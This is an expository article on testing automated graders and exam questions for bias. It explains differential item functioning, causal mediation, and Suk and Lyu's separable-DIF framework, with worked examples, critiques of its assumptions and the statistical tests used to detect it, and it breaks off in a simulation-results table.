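# Auditing AI graders for bias by splitting group membership into causal components

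## Group differences in scores, item bias and what counts as a cause

An automated grader is a computer program that assigns a score, rank or class to a piece of work, such as an essay or a job application. Suppose a college uses a language model to mark its entrance essays pass or fail, and wants the marks to reflect how well each applicant can build an argument. Of 100 applicants whose first language is English, 65 pass, compared with 45 of 100 applicants with another first language. These pass rates fit two explanations. The grader may be penalising unidiomatic phrasing that has no bearing on the argument. Or the applicants with another first language may have had less teaching in this sort of essay and argue less well on average, in which case an unbiased grader would produce the same 20-point gap.

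Specialists in educational testing have worked on this problem since the 1960s, at first for whole tests and later for individual exam questions, which they call items. The *construct* is the quality that a test exists to measure, here skill in argument. *Impact* is a real difference between groups in how that quality is distributed. *Differential item functioning*, or DIF, is a difference in results between people who belong to different groups but have the same ability. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, propose a way of tracing DIF to causes that somebody could change, and they start from the standard definition:

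P(Y=1 | Θ=θ, A=a) ≠ P(Y=1 | Θ=θ, A=a')

Y is the result, with 1 for a correct answer (or a pass). Θ is the person's ability on the construct, A is group membership, and a and a' are two different groups. An item has DIF if the inequality holds at some ability level θ. The history *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) credits this idea to Scheuneman, who in 1979 called an item unbiased when people of equal ability have the same chance of answering correctly regardless of their group.

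Test developers used to speak of "item bias". According to Zumbo's *Three Generations of DIF Analyses* (2007), the term "differential item functioning" (DIF) was attractive because it was more neutral on a politically sensitive subject, and because it let people report a difference before deciding whether it was a bias. Zumbo uses "item impact" for DIF that comes from true differences in ability. Suk and Lyu's usage is clearer, because their definition of DIF compares people of equal ability and so excludes impact.

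### One gap, two sources

Suppose, unrealistically, that the college knows which applicants argue well and which argue badly. The numbers below are invented. In this version the whole gap comes from ability:

| Impact, no DIF | First language English | Other first language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong arguers | 56 of 70 pass (80%) | 24 of 30 pass (80%) |
| Weak arguers | 9 of 30 pass (30%) | 21 of 70 pass (30%) |
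| Everyone | 65 of 100 pass | 45 of 100 pass |

A strong arguer has an 80% chance of passing in either group, and a weak one has a 30% chance. The English speakers do better overall only because more of them are strong. Now keep the same totals and make the groups equally able:

| DIF, no impact | First language English | Other first language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong arguers | 45 of 50 pass (90%) | 35 of 50 pass (70%) |
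| Weak arguers | 20 of 50 pass (40%) | 10 of 50 pass (20%) |
| Everyone | 65 of 100 pass | 45 of 100 pass |

The bottom rows of the two tables are identical, but in this one an applicant with another first language loses 20 points at either level of skill. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, quotes the 2014 edition of the testing profession's *Standards*, according to which an actual gap in most cases "may be some combination of real differences and bias".

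The tutorial *Checking Equity*, written for biology educators, uses a real test and a simulated one to show that comparing groups' total scores is not enough to establish whether a test is fair. The real test is a 20-question inventory on homeostasis taken by 669 undergraduates. Men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, a statistically significant gap, yet three different methods found no question with differential item functioning (DIF). The simulated test has generated answers for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with exactly the same distribution of total scores in both groups (a mean of 11.60) and DIF built into two questions. All the methods flagged both questions.

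### Finding people of equal ability

Analysts can't observe ability directly, so they have to estimate it. They usually do this with *anchor items*, questions they assume are free of DIF. They score everyone on the anchors, often with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is, and then compare how people with similar anchor scores do on the suspect question. This is circular, because analysts have to know that some questions are unbiased before they can look for biased ones. Many analysts instead match people on their total test score, which includes the suspect questions.

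The *Mantel-Haenszel* check works on a matched table like the ones above. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, brought it to the study of item bias. At each score level the analyst compares the odds of success in the two groups, then pools the levels into a single odds ratio, where 1 means no DIF. For the first invented table the pooled ratio is exactly 1. For the second it is about 3.1, so at equal skill an English speaker's odds of passing are roughly three times as high. The *logistic-regression* check fits an equation for each item instead:

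log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁·(score) + b₂·(group) + b₃·(score × group)

If b₂ differs from zero and b₃ does not, one group has the advantage at every score level (uniform DIF). If b₃ differs from zero, the size of the advantage changes with the score, and the advantage may switch to the other group (non-uniform DIF). Mantel-Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF. With either check, an analyst who tests twenty items at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so a correction for multiple tests is standard. Both checks are old but still in use. For example, *Improving olfactory assessment* applies the regression version to a 16-item smell test to compare women with men.

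These checks for item bias compare men and women with the same total score, so they depend on that total being a fair measure of understanding. *Checking Equity* concludes from its homeostasis data that the gap between men and women reflects a real difference in understanding. That may well be right, but the evidence is not strong enough to establish it. Only 246 students identified as men and 405 as women, and the tutorial itself recommends 500 per group for its most demanding method. Even a larger sample would not reveal a bias shared equally by every question. If all twenty questions disadvantaged women to the same degree, women's totals would fall too. Each woman would then be compared with men who knew less than she did, and no single question would stand out.

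The blind spot is worse for an automated grader because one program marks every essay, so any bias it has can affect every mark. Matching applicants on their average mark from that program would hide much of the bias, so the measure of ability has to come from outside the grader.

A solid DIF finding does not establish that an item is unfair. *Checking Equity* describes a Czech medical-school entrance test on which women outperformed equally able men on an item about childhood illnesses. Reviewers attributed the difference to Czech women spending more time with children. The faculty kept the item because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* similarly separates "benign" from "adverse" DIF. It warns that no unambiguous quantitative method can tell them apart and recommends interviews, focus groups and expert review. However,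 Zumbo quotes a 1993 account in which test developers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the large American testing organisation, could not explain why "some perfectly reasonable items have large DIF values".

### Potential outcomes and causal paths

DIF is an association. The college can learn from it that equally able applicants from different groups get different marks, but not why. Suk argues that even unlimited data of the same kind would not explain the difference, because the missing information is causal.

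Causal claims are usually stated in terms of *potential outcomes*, which Holland (1986) explains in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. For a fourth grader who could follow either a new arithmetic programme (t) or the standard one (c), Y(t) is the test score the child would get after the new programme and Y(c) is the score after the standard one. The effect of the new programme on this child is Y(t) − Y(c). No one can observe this effect, because the child goes through the year once and gets only one of the two scores. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead, E[Y(t)] − E[Y(c)], by assigning some children to each programme at random and comparing the group means.

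Holland contrasts the child with a light switch. Someone who flicks the switch on and off might reasonably claim to know both outcomes for the same room, as long as nothing else is making the light flicker. Software is more like the switch. An auditor can submit an essay, change one phrase and submit it again. If the grader always gives the same text the same mark, the difference in marks is the effect of changing that phrase in that essay.

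Without random assignment, other causes get in the way. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together though neither causes the other. The country where an applicant grew up influences both first language and spelling habits, for instance, and a grader that marks down British spellings would produce a link between first language and marks by that route. A *mediator* is different, because it lies on the path from a cause to its effect. In the essay example ability is a mediator:

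```
group membership (A) ───────────────────────→ result (Y)
        │                                         ↑
        └────────────→ ability (Θ) ───────────────┘
```

The lower route is the *indirect effect*, in which group membership influences schooling, schooling influences skill, and skill influences the mark. The upper arrow is the *direct effect*, the influence of group membership on the mark that doesn't pass through skill. Suk treats only the direct effect as unfair and the indirect effect as permissible, because skill is a legitimate reason for scores to differ. She adds that this division has to be defended on substantive and moral grounds.

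DIF can appear without a direct effect, even though both are defined with ability held fixed. Suppose private tuition improves applicants' arguments and also teaches them an essay template that the grader rewards. Applicants with another first language start with less skill, so those who reach a given level will, on average, have had more tuition than English speakers at that level. They will also know the template better and so get higher marks at equal ability. The analyst finds DIF in their favour even though the direct effect (the upper arrow) is absent. The analyst can avoid this by measuring tuition and comparing applicants who match on both tuition and ability.

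This is one of several conditions for separating a direct from an indirect effect. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of racial disparities in Louisiana, lists four, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. In terms of the graph, the first three require the analyst to control for confounding between group and result, between ability and result, and between group and ability. The fourth is that group membership must not influence any confounder of ability and result. This is hard to believe for race, gender or first language, which influence so much of a person's life. In the tuition example, the fourth condition fails if first language affects who gets a tutor.

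Whether an effect counts as "direct" also depends on how much detail the analyst includes in the causal graph. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) compares a simple graph, with an arrow straight from race to wages, with a fuller one that includes workers' position in a segmented labour market. It argues that the causal facts do not determine which graph to use. Similarly, if an auditor of an AI grader adds a node for phrasing between first language and the mark, a direct effect becomes an indirect one through phrasing. This doesn't help an applicant who lost marks for an odd preposition, but it gives the auditor something specific to investigate.

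### Whether group membership can be a cause

So far A has appeared in the graph as if it were a treatment like the arithmetic programme. Read literally, the arrow from A to Y concerns the mark an applicant would have received if she had grown up speaking another language, or been a man, with her ability unchanged. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such counterfactuals mean anything.

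Holland, who was head of statistical research at ETS, wrote in the same year as his DIF report with Thayer that a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score, "whereas the student's race or gender cannot". In his model, a cause is something to which each person could have been exposed or not exposed. Schooling meets this definition, but an attribute does not, because its value for a given person could not have been different, so one of the two potential outcomes is undefined. In *Causation and Manipulation*, Greiner traces the slogan for this view, "no causation without manipulation", to Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin. Under this view, the manipulation may be unethical or physically out of reach, so long as one can say what it would be.

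Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, proposes that researchers keep race in their studies and look at how it interacts with causes, for example by testing whether a teaching programme helps one group more than another. In that example, the programme is the cause, and race describes who it works for.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward allow many more things to count as causes. Suk and Lyu illustrate this view with Pearl's example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although no one can move the moon. On Pearl's account, an intervention need not be anything a person could do. One writes down a model in which each variable depends on its causes, replaces the equation that determines A with a chosen value, and works out what happens to Y. Lewis (2026) reports in *Non-Manipulable Causes* that Pearl applied this reasoning to race, gender and obesity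 in a 2018 reply to the manipulation objection.

The moon example seems decisive as a general objection to the slogan, but it helps less with gender. We can use physics to work out what would happen if the moon had half its mass, but no comparable theory settles what else about a person would change along with her gender, such as her upbringing, her choice of school subjects or the way people talk to her. Two analysts can therefore set A to the same value while imagining quite different lives. Both can do the calculation, but their answers will depend on which life the model assumes.

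Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with racial gaps in health. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) wanted a causal interpretation of race in regression analyses that did not require imagining a change in race itself. They suggested asking instead about factors that policy can change, such as income or education. For example, how much of the gap would remain if the disadvantaged group had the same income distribution as the other group? That question has a definite meaning, and a government could act on the answer.

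VanderWeele and Robinson point out that the interpretation still depends on whether the analyst controls for socioeconomic status early or late in life. The review *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that status at birth may act as a confounder, while status in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator, so the racial gap that remains after adjustment means something different in each case. The adjustment also doesn't identify what causes the remaining gap. This is a serious drawback for someone checking a grader, because the unfair part of the gap is the part that remains after adjusting for ability.

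Other researchers manipulate what a decision-maker perceives, for example by swapping the names on résumés. This is a real experiment, but it doesn't change the rest of the applicant's history. Suk and Lyu side with Holland because they want to give test developers something to fix, and a finding that "gender" caused a wrong answer doesn't do that. Their proposal still considers the direct path, but it splits group membership into components that someone could in principle change, such as familiarity with the subject matter of a question.

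## Two exam questions: splitting group membership into components

Suk and Lyu work out their proposal on two algebra questions. The first is about basketball and comes from a mid-1980s SAT, the American college admissions test. Rosser's 1989 report on the SAT's gender gap found that this question had the widest gap between boys and girls on the 1987 test, with about 27% more boys than girls getting it right. The second is about bicycles and tricycles and comes from the 2019 Algebra I paper of the Regents exams, which New York State uses to decide who can graduate from high school. Pupils must already know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. A pupil still learning English may be able to solve the equations, but she can't set them up if she has never met the word "tricycle".

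Rosser's figure is a raw gap, so on its own it can't separate DIF from impact. Suk and Lyu deal with this by assuming that boys and girls are equally good at algebra, citing a 2008 article by Hyde and colleagues. This assumption is not very secure, because teenagers choose whether to sit the SAT, and two groups that are equal across all schools can be unequal among those who take it.

For the bicycle question, they assume instead that English-language learners ("English learners" from here on) have lower algebra ability on average, because these students learned algebra from lessons they only partly understood. The gap on this question therefore has an unfair part and a permissible part.

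### Cigarettes without nicotine

The technique for separating the two parts comes from medical statistics. In 2010 James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed studying how a treatment works by splitting it into components and asking what each would do on its own. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) explains the idea with cigarettes. Suppose researchers get half of a group of smokers to quit in a randomised trial, then record who develops high blood pressure and who has a heart attack. Suppose also that nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale in a year. How many heart attacks would there be if all the smokers switched to them?

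Nobody in the trial smoked a nicotine-free cigarette, but the trial can still answer the question if three things are true. Nicotine must cause heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, the rest of the smoke must have no effect on blood pressure, and no unmeasured factor may influence both blood pressure and heart attacks. People who switch will then have the blood pressure of quitters but, at any given blood pressure, the heart-attack risk of smokers:

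risk = P(attack | smoker, high)·P(high | quitter) + P(attack | smoker, normal)·P(normal | quitter)

In this invented example, high blood pressure affects 40% of smokers and 20% of quitters. A smoker's risk of a heart attack is 10% with high blood pressure and 4% without it, while a quitter's risk is 6% with it and 2% without it. Overall, 6.4% of smokers and 2.8% of quitters have a heart attack. For nicotine-free cigarettes, the formula gives a heart attack risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%.

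Suk and Lyu retell this example with the roles swapped, so that nicotine acts on the heart directly and the other ingredients work through blood pressure. The same trial data then give 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.6%. The data fit both versions equally well, so the analyst has to use biological knowledge from outside the trial to decide which component takes which path.

Nicotine and the rest of the smoke can occur in four combinations, but the trial has only two, since smokers get both and quitters get neither. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) describes the same problem in drug trials, where estimates for the two missing arms depend on assumptions that the existing data can't test. Researchers can test those assumptions once the new cigarettes are on sale, by assigning people to smoke them and checking whether the rate is 5.2%.

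The older *natural direct effect* can't be checked this way. In the cigarette example, it uses Y(smoke, M(quit)), the outcome for a woman if she smoked but had the blood pressure, M, that she would have had after quitting. We can observe that blood pressure only if she quits, and then we can't observe what would have happened if she had kept smoking. Estimating the effect therefore usually requires *cross-world independence*, the assumption that blood pressure in the world where women quit is unrelated to outcomes in the world where they smoke.

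Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe a hypothetical case in which this assumption fails. Researchers want to know how much of the benefit of knee replacement comes from faster walking. A gene slows walking in people who don't have the operation and worsens scarring in people who do. The gene doesn't confound walking speed with quality of life within either group, so an analyst would not detect the problem. But it links walking speed *without* surgery to quality of life *with* surgery, and the natural effect combines these two quantities.

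Robins and colleagues note that Pearl found the same idea in a 1996 American court opinion on job discrimination, which depends on what the employer would have done if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same. For the bicycle question, the equivalent is a student who grew up speaking English but has the algebra ability she would have had as an English learner. Decomposition replaces this student with one an experimenter could produce.

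### Two kinds of separable DIF

Suk and Lyu apply the decomposition to group membership. The *irrelevant component*, A_Y, is a changeable part of group membership that affects the answer but is unrelated to the construct. For the basketball question, this component is exposure to male-dominated sports. A test developer could change it by giving everyone either a short lesson on the rules of basketball or an irrelevant lesson.

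Write Y(a_Y) for the answer a candidate would give if an experimenter set her exposure to a_Y. The question has *simple separable DIF* if, at some ability θ,

P(Y(a_Y)=1 | Θ=θ) ≠ P(Y(a_Y′)=1 | Θ=θ)

where a_Y and a_Y′ are two levels of exposure. This definition is for cases without impact.

The bicycle question has impact, so we also need a *relevant component*, A_Θ, which is a changeable part of group membership that affects the answer only through ability. Here A_Y is English vocabulary, which a brief session before the exam could change by teaching that "bi-" means two and "tri-" means three. A_Θ is how well the pupil understands maths lessons, which a school could change by providing a teacher who speaks her first language.

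```
               ┌→ vocabulary (A_Y) ────────────────────────────┐
group (A) ─────┤                                               ├→ answer (Y)
               └→ language of lessons (A_Θ) ──→ ability (Θ) ───┘
```

A question has *general separable DIF* if, at some ability θ,

P(Y(a_Y, a_Θ)=1 | Θ(a_Θ)=θ) ≠ P(Y(a_Y′, a_Θ)=1 | Θ(a_Θ)=θ)

Θ(a_Θ) is the ability a pupil would reach with lessons of type a_Θ. Lessons and ability are the same on both sides of the inequality, and only the vocabulary differs.

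This is a *conditional separable effect*, which Stensrud, Robins and colleagues developed in *Conditional Separable Effects* (2020) for outcomes that exist only for some people. They use a trial that gave men with prostate cancer either docetaxel with estramustine or mitoxantrone with prednisone, and ask how the men's quality of life changed over a year. That change is undefined for men who died. About 79% survived in the docetaxel arm and 72% in the other, so the survivors in the two arms may be different sorts of men, even though a direct comparison would treat them as alike.

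Stensrud and colleagues instead compare docetaxel plus estramustine with docetaxel plus prednisone, a combination that neither arm received. If neither estramustine nor prednisone affects survival, the same men survive on docetaxel whichever of the two they take with it. Quality of life fell by 4.4 points with estramustine and by an estimated 5.5 to 6.1 points with prednisone, but the uncertainty was too large to say which combination is better.

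Ability plays the same role here as survival does in the cancer trial. If a session on prefixes does not change algebra ability, the pupils at level θ are the same with or without the session, and any difference in their answers is an effect of the session on those pupils. We would be comparing different pupils if the session changed their ability.

### The assumptions and how they fail

The bicycle question needs the following assumptions, where W stands for the measured covariates. Suk and Lyu measure the family's socioeconomic status and the pupil's immigration status.

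- *Determinism*: A = A_Y = A_Θ for everyone in the observed data. Every English learner has a poor English vocabulary and struggles to follow lessons, and no other pupil does. A single English learner who knows the word "tricycle" breaks it.
- *Consistency*: if A = a, then Y = Y(a, a) and Θ = Θ(a). Pupils' actual ability and answers are the ones they would have had if an experimenter had assigned them the components they already have. There must be only one version of each component, and one pupil's components must not affect another pupil's answer. This fails if five minutes on prefixes doesn't do for a pupil what years of speaking English do. It also fails if she whispers what she learned to her neighbour.
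- *Ignorability*: among pupils with the same W, group membership is independent of the potential answers and abilities, as if a coin had decided it. This fails if schools are quicker to class a pupil as an English learner when her maths marks are already poor.
- *Positivity*: both groups occur at every value of W, and every relevant ability level occurs in both. This fails if no English learner from a poor family reaches the top level, because there is then nobody to compare with the other pupils there.
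- *Dismissible component conditions*: these concern a future trial that randomly assigns vocabulary and language of lessons separately. At a given vocabulary, ability and W, the language of lessons must make no difference to the answer. This fails if pupils who learned algebra in Spanish don't know how English exams phrase a problem. At a given language of lessons and W, vocabulary must make no difference to ability. This fails if a larger vocabulary helps pupils follow the textbook.

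The simple version for the basketball question makes the same assumptions with A_Θ left out, and compares boys and girls of the same ability. Suk and Lyu assume that gender is unconfounded, so W is empty.

The dismissible component conditions also fail if an unmeasured factor affects both ability and the answer, as private tuition did in the essay example. Measuring the factor doesn't always help. Robins and colleagues prove that if both components influence the same intermediate variable, nobody can recover the four-arm results from the two observed arms.

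A milder failure leaves the effect meaningful but incomplete. In *Generalized Interpretation and Identification of Separable Effects in Competing Event Settings*, Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020) split a blood-pressure treatment into one component that acts on the kidneys and another that lowers blood pressure. Lower blood pressure can itself damage the kidneys, and the effect of the kidney component excludes this damage. Similarly, if hard-to-follow lessons make pupils anxious in English exams, the effect of vocabulary is only part of the unfair gap.

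The weak point in the bicycle question is the choice of components. Suk and Lyu call them "English lexical proficiency" and "instructional English comprehension", and these overlap because following a lesson takes vocabulary. If A_Y means vocabulary in general, it almost certainly affects how much algebra a pupil learns. If it means knowing the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-", that problem goes away, since knowing them doesn't help anyone learn algebra. But determinism then looks very implausible, because a Spanish speaker who knows *bicicleta* and *triciclo* already knows the prefixes. A narrower component is easier to separate from ability but tracks the group less closely.

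### The proof, line by line

Let a stand for English learners and a′ for other pupils. The proof has to find the success rate of pupils who have had an English learner's lessons but have other pupils' vocabulary, in other words Y(a′, a) at ability Θ(a) = θ. Suk and Lyu start from something in the records, the success rate of the other pupils at ability θ:

```
P(Y=1 | A=a′, Θ=θ, W)
  = P(Y=1 | A_Y=a′, A_Θ=a′, Θ=θ, W)            determinism
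  = P(Y=1 | A_Y=a′, A_Θ=a, Θ=θ, W)             dismissible component condition
  = P(Y(a′,a)=1 | A_Y=a′, A_Θ=a, Θ(a)=θ, W)    consistency
  = P(Y(a′,a)=1 | Θ(a)=θ, W)                   ignorability, positivity
```

Determinism allows the condition "not an English learner" to be replaced with "good vocabulary and lessons she could follow". The next line replaces those lessons with an English learner's lessons, because lessons don't affect the answer once ability and vocabulary are fixed. By consistency, the answers of pupils with these components are their potential answers under the same components. Ignorability then removes the condition that the pupils had those components, which leaves the quantity the proof set out to derive.

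The swap is flawed because it conditions on pupils having a good vocabulary and struggling to follow their lessons, a combination that determinism ruled out one line earlier. A probability conditional on an event that never happens is undefined. Robins and colleagues warn against this step in a footnote to the nicotine example.

The result still holds if the steps are reordered so that none refers to an empty group. In the hypothetical trial, every combination of components exists. By the dismissible component condition, pupils in the trial with good vocabulary and hard-to-follow lessons do as well, at ability θ, as those with good vocabulary and easy-to-follow lessons. The latter have matching components, so by consistency and ignorability, their success rate equals the one in the records.

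The proof also needs to know how common ability θ would be if everyone had an English learner's lessons. Since vocabulary doesn't affect ability, the English learners in the records supply this directly:

f(Θ(a)=θ | W) = f(Θ=θ | A=a, W)

Here f is a *density*, the height of the ability curve at θ. Putting the two results together and averaging over W gives the effect:

τ(θ) = E_W[ {E(Y | A=a, Θ=θ, W) − E(Y | A=a′, Θ=θ, W)} · f(Θ=θ | A=a, W) ] / E_W[ f(Θ=θ | A=a, W) ]

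The braces contain the gap between the two groups at the same ability and covariates. The density weights this gap, and the denominator makes the weights add up to one.

Suppose W takes only two values, low and high family income, and both are equally common. The numbers are invented:

| Family income | Share of pupils | Gap at ability θ | Density of θ among English learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
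| Low | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

The numerator is 0.5 × (−0.20) × 0.40 + 0.5 × (−0.10) × 0.20 = −0.05. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. The effect is −0.05 / 0.30 = −0.167, so having an English learner's vocabulary lowers the outcome for these pupils by 16.7 percentage points. A plain average of the two gaps would be −0.15, but the low-income gap gets twice the weight of the other because, if everyone had an English learner's lessons, two-thirds of the pupils at ability θ would come from low-income families.

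The effect of vocabulary also depends on which lessons the analyst holds fixed. If the densities among the other pupils were 0.20 and 0.40 instead, the effect with those pupils' lessons held fixed would be −0.133.

### The same number with a new meaning

The formula for simple separable DIF, with X for the covariates, is shorter:

τ(θ) = E{E(Y | A=a, Θ=θ, X) | Θ=θ} − E{E(Y | A=a′, Θ=θ, X) | Θ=θ}

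This is the ordinary adjusted difference between two groups. The analyst compares boys and girls who match on ability and covariates, then averages over the covariates. The basketball question has no covariates, so the formula reduces to the gap at equal ability, which is the quantity in the standard definition of DIF.

The formula's derivation uses determinism, consistency, ignorability and positivity, but not the dismissible component conditions. Suk and Lyu acknowledge in their supplement that the formula is a purely statistical contrast without those conditions and the effect of the component with them. If girls score 12 points lower than equally able boys, the formula gives 12 points whether or not the conditions hold. The analyst can say that a lack of exposure to sport lowers girls' scores by 12 points only if they do hold.

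That large step rests only on an assumption. Another analyst who thinks the real cause is that boys are more willing to guess could name willingness to guess as the irrelevant component, apply the same formula and get the same 12 points. The data can't show which analyst is right, because determinism makes exposure and guessing both identical to gender. Suk and Lyu exclude this possibility by assuming that sports exposure is the only irrelevant component. They remark that others are difficult to imagine, but willingness to guess seems a plausible one. An experiment could settle the matter, for example by teaching the rules of basketball to a random half of the candidates.

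The general formula changes the number, as the worked example showed, but only by changing the weights. It still uses the gap between the two groups, so it also doesn't reveal when an analyst has named the wrong component.

### The determinism condition

Suk and Lyu write that the link between gender and exposure to sport "likely held strictly in the 1980s". Taken literally, this can't be right, since some girls played basketball and some boys avoided it. Suppose knowing basketball adds 20 points to anybody's chance of success, 80% of boys and 30% of girls know it, and nothing else differs between them. The gap between boys and girls of equal ability is then 10 points. An analyst who assumes that all boys and no girls know basketball will report those 10 points as the effect of knowing it, which is half the true effect.

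Suk and Lyu create determinism in their simulations by deleting simulated people. In the simple version, the program draws each person's group and irrelevant component separately, then keeps only the people whose two values match, about half of them. An exam board could do the same only if it had measured the component, and then it would not need to assume determinism.

Suk and Lyu defend the determinism condition using the "bundle of sticks", a phrase Sen and Wasow used in 2016 for the many separate elements that make up race. On this view, gender consists of roles, expectations and exposures, rather than being a trait that causes different experiences, so it is natural to treat a girl as someone with a girl's exposures. Suk and Lyu conclude that determinism is "arguably met" in studies of test questions.

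Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) start from the same premise in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* and argue that if such things constitute a group, a causal graph can't treat them as separate parts. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Pearl's graph has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. This assumes *modularity*, which means that one could change either mechanism without changing the other.

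Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this with an analogy. In their example, a causal graph shows being Catholic as a cause of believing in papal infallibility and attending Sunday Mass. Modularity then implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. But the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. They compare this change to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion rather than a different kind of water. Similarly, if unequal exposure to sport is part of what gender is, equalising it would change the category whose components the analyst is trying to separate.

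This is a good objection to claims about what gender does "on its own". It has less force against a lesson on basketball, which changes what one candidate knows without changing the social meaning of gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, and give the example of Clara, a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and hasn't been to Mass since she was six.

Clara is a bigger problem for the bundle-of-sticks defence. Determinism is a claim about every individual in the data, and it doesn't follow from a claim about what makes up the category. A society can associate basketball with boys while thousands of girls play it. So social constructivism doesn't imply the condition that Suk and Lyu want, and its stronger form casts doubt on the separate interventions too.

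They reply to researchers who reject determinism that if some people's components don't match, the data contain all four combinations of A_Y and A_Θ, and the analyst should treat them as four treatments instead of two. This is sensible because it removes the need to infer two missing arms from the others. But it requires measuring the components, which an ordinary DIF study doesn't do. It also brings back confounding, because nobody assigned the combinations at random. Girls who play basketball may differ from other girls in ways that affect how they do on the question.

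Determinism isn't necessary even with two arms. Stensrud and colleagues replace it with a weaker condition, the *modified treatment assumption*, which requires that setting both new treatments to the same level has the same results as the old treatment at that level. The new treatments don't have to be physical parts of the old one. They imagine changing a cancer drug's chemistry so that it no longer causes nausea but still kills cancer cells. A six-arm trial, with the two original treatments and the four combinations of the new ones, could show that the assumption is false.

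A test developer can't run those two extra arms, because she would have to assign candidates a gender or a first language. She could still teach basketball to a random sample of girls and compare them with boys of the same ability. If the girls caught up, that would support sports exposure as the explanation. If they still did worse, either the lesson was a poor substitute for years of playing and watching the game, or something else in the bundle was affecting their answers.

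## A mathematics pretest: detecting component-driven bias in data

The formulas for separable DIF require exact success rates. A test developer has only a few thousand answer sheets and an estimate of each person's ability, so some gap will appear by chance even if the question is fair. Suk and Lyu offer two statistical tests for whether a gap is too large to be chance, one for groups of equal ability and one for groups with impact. They tried both on simulated data, then used the equal-ability test on a real mathematics pretest.

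### Causal forests for groups of equal ability

With one or two covariates, the analyst could make a table of matched people and read the gap from it, but with many covariates, most cells would be nearly empty.

A *causal forest* avoids this by using many decision trees. The program first predicts each person's answer and group from ability and covariates, then subtracts the predictions to leave the variation that those measurements don't explain. It then grows trees that sort people into clusters so that the gap between the groups differs as much as possible from cluster to cluster. Each tree uses one part of the sample to choose the clusters and another part to measure the gaps, so that noise doesn't look like a pattern. Averaging over the trees gives an estimated gap for every person.

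These estimates can be wrong, so the program corrects each one using the person's actual answer. The result is a *doubly robust score*:

score = (p₁ − p₀) + A·(Y − p₁)/e − (1 − A)·(Y − p₀)/(1 − e)

Here A is 1 for the group under study and 0 for the other group, p₁ and p₀ are the predicted chances of success in each group, and e is the predicted chance of belonging to the group under study. Suppose half the candidates are girls, and the forest predicts success rates of 50% for girls and 60% for boys. The prediction for boys is right, but only 40% of the girls succeed. A girl who answers correctly gets a score of −0.10 + 0.50/0.5 = 0.90, and one who answers wrongly gets −0.10 − 0.50/0.5 = −1.10, so the girls average −0.30. The boys average −0.10. The overall average is −0.20, which is the true gap, even though the forest predicted a gap of −0.10. The average is also right if the predicted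 chances of success are wrong but the predicted group memberships are right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust".

The last step is an ordinary regression of the scores on ability:

score = β₀ + β₁·(ability)

β₀ is the gap at average ability, and β₁ is the change in the gap for each extra unit of ability. A *Wald test* checks whether both could be zero, and the analyst reports separable DIF if the p-value is below 0.05. A straight line can miss a gap that favours girls at both ends of the ability range and boys in the middle. Suk and Lyu suggest adding curved terms if the analyst expects something like that.

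### Regression trees for groups with impact

If the groups differ in ability, the analyst needs the weighted formula from the bicycle question. Suk and Lyu estimate it with *Bayesian additive regression trees* (BART), which predict an answer by adding up the outputs of many small trees. The program produces many versions of the fitted model, called draws, all of them plausible given the data. If the draws disagree about an effect, the data don't pin it down. The procedure for the bicycle question is as follows:

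1. Fit BART to predict the answer from group, ability and covariates.
2. Choose a grid of ability values, for example from two standard deviations below average to two above.
3. At each grid value, use each draw to predict every pupil's chance of success twice, once as an English learner and once as another pupil. Keep her covariates as they are, and subtract one prediction from the other.
4. Average these differences over the pupils, weighting each by how common that ability is among English learners with the same covariates.
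5. Average over the draws to get the estimated effect of vocabulary at that ability.
6. Find the share of draws above zero and the share below, and double the smaller share to get a p-value.
7. Correct the p-values for multiple testing, and report separable DIF if any is still below 0.05.

If 990 of 1,000 draws show a negative effect at some ability level and 10 show a positive one, the p-value is 0.02. This test can detect a curved pattern because it estimates the effect separately at each ability level, but those separate tests require a correction for multiple testing. With five ability levels on the grid, the crudest correction multiplies the p-value by five, raising it to 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

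### How often the tests find a simulated bias

Suk and Lyu ran 500 simulations for each condition. The table gives the *power* of each test, the share of simulations in which it detected a bias that was present. The bias in this table is the same size at every ability level. The columns show results for tests using people's true ability, an estimate from 60 anchor items, and an estimate from 30.

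| People | Causal forest, true ability | 60 anchors | 30 anchors | BART, true ability | 60 anchors | 30 anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.450 | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.084 |
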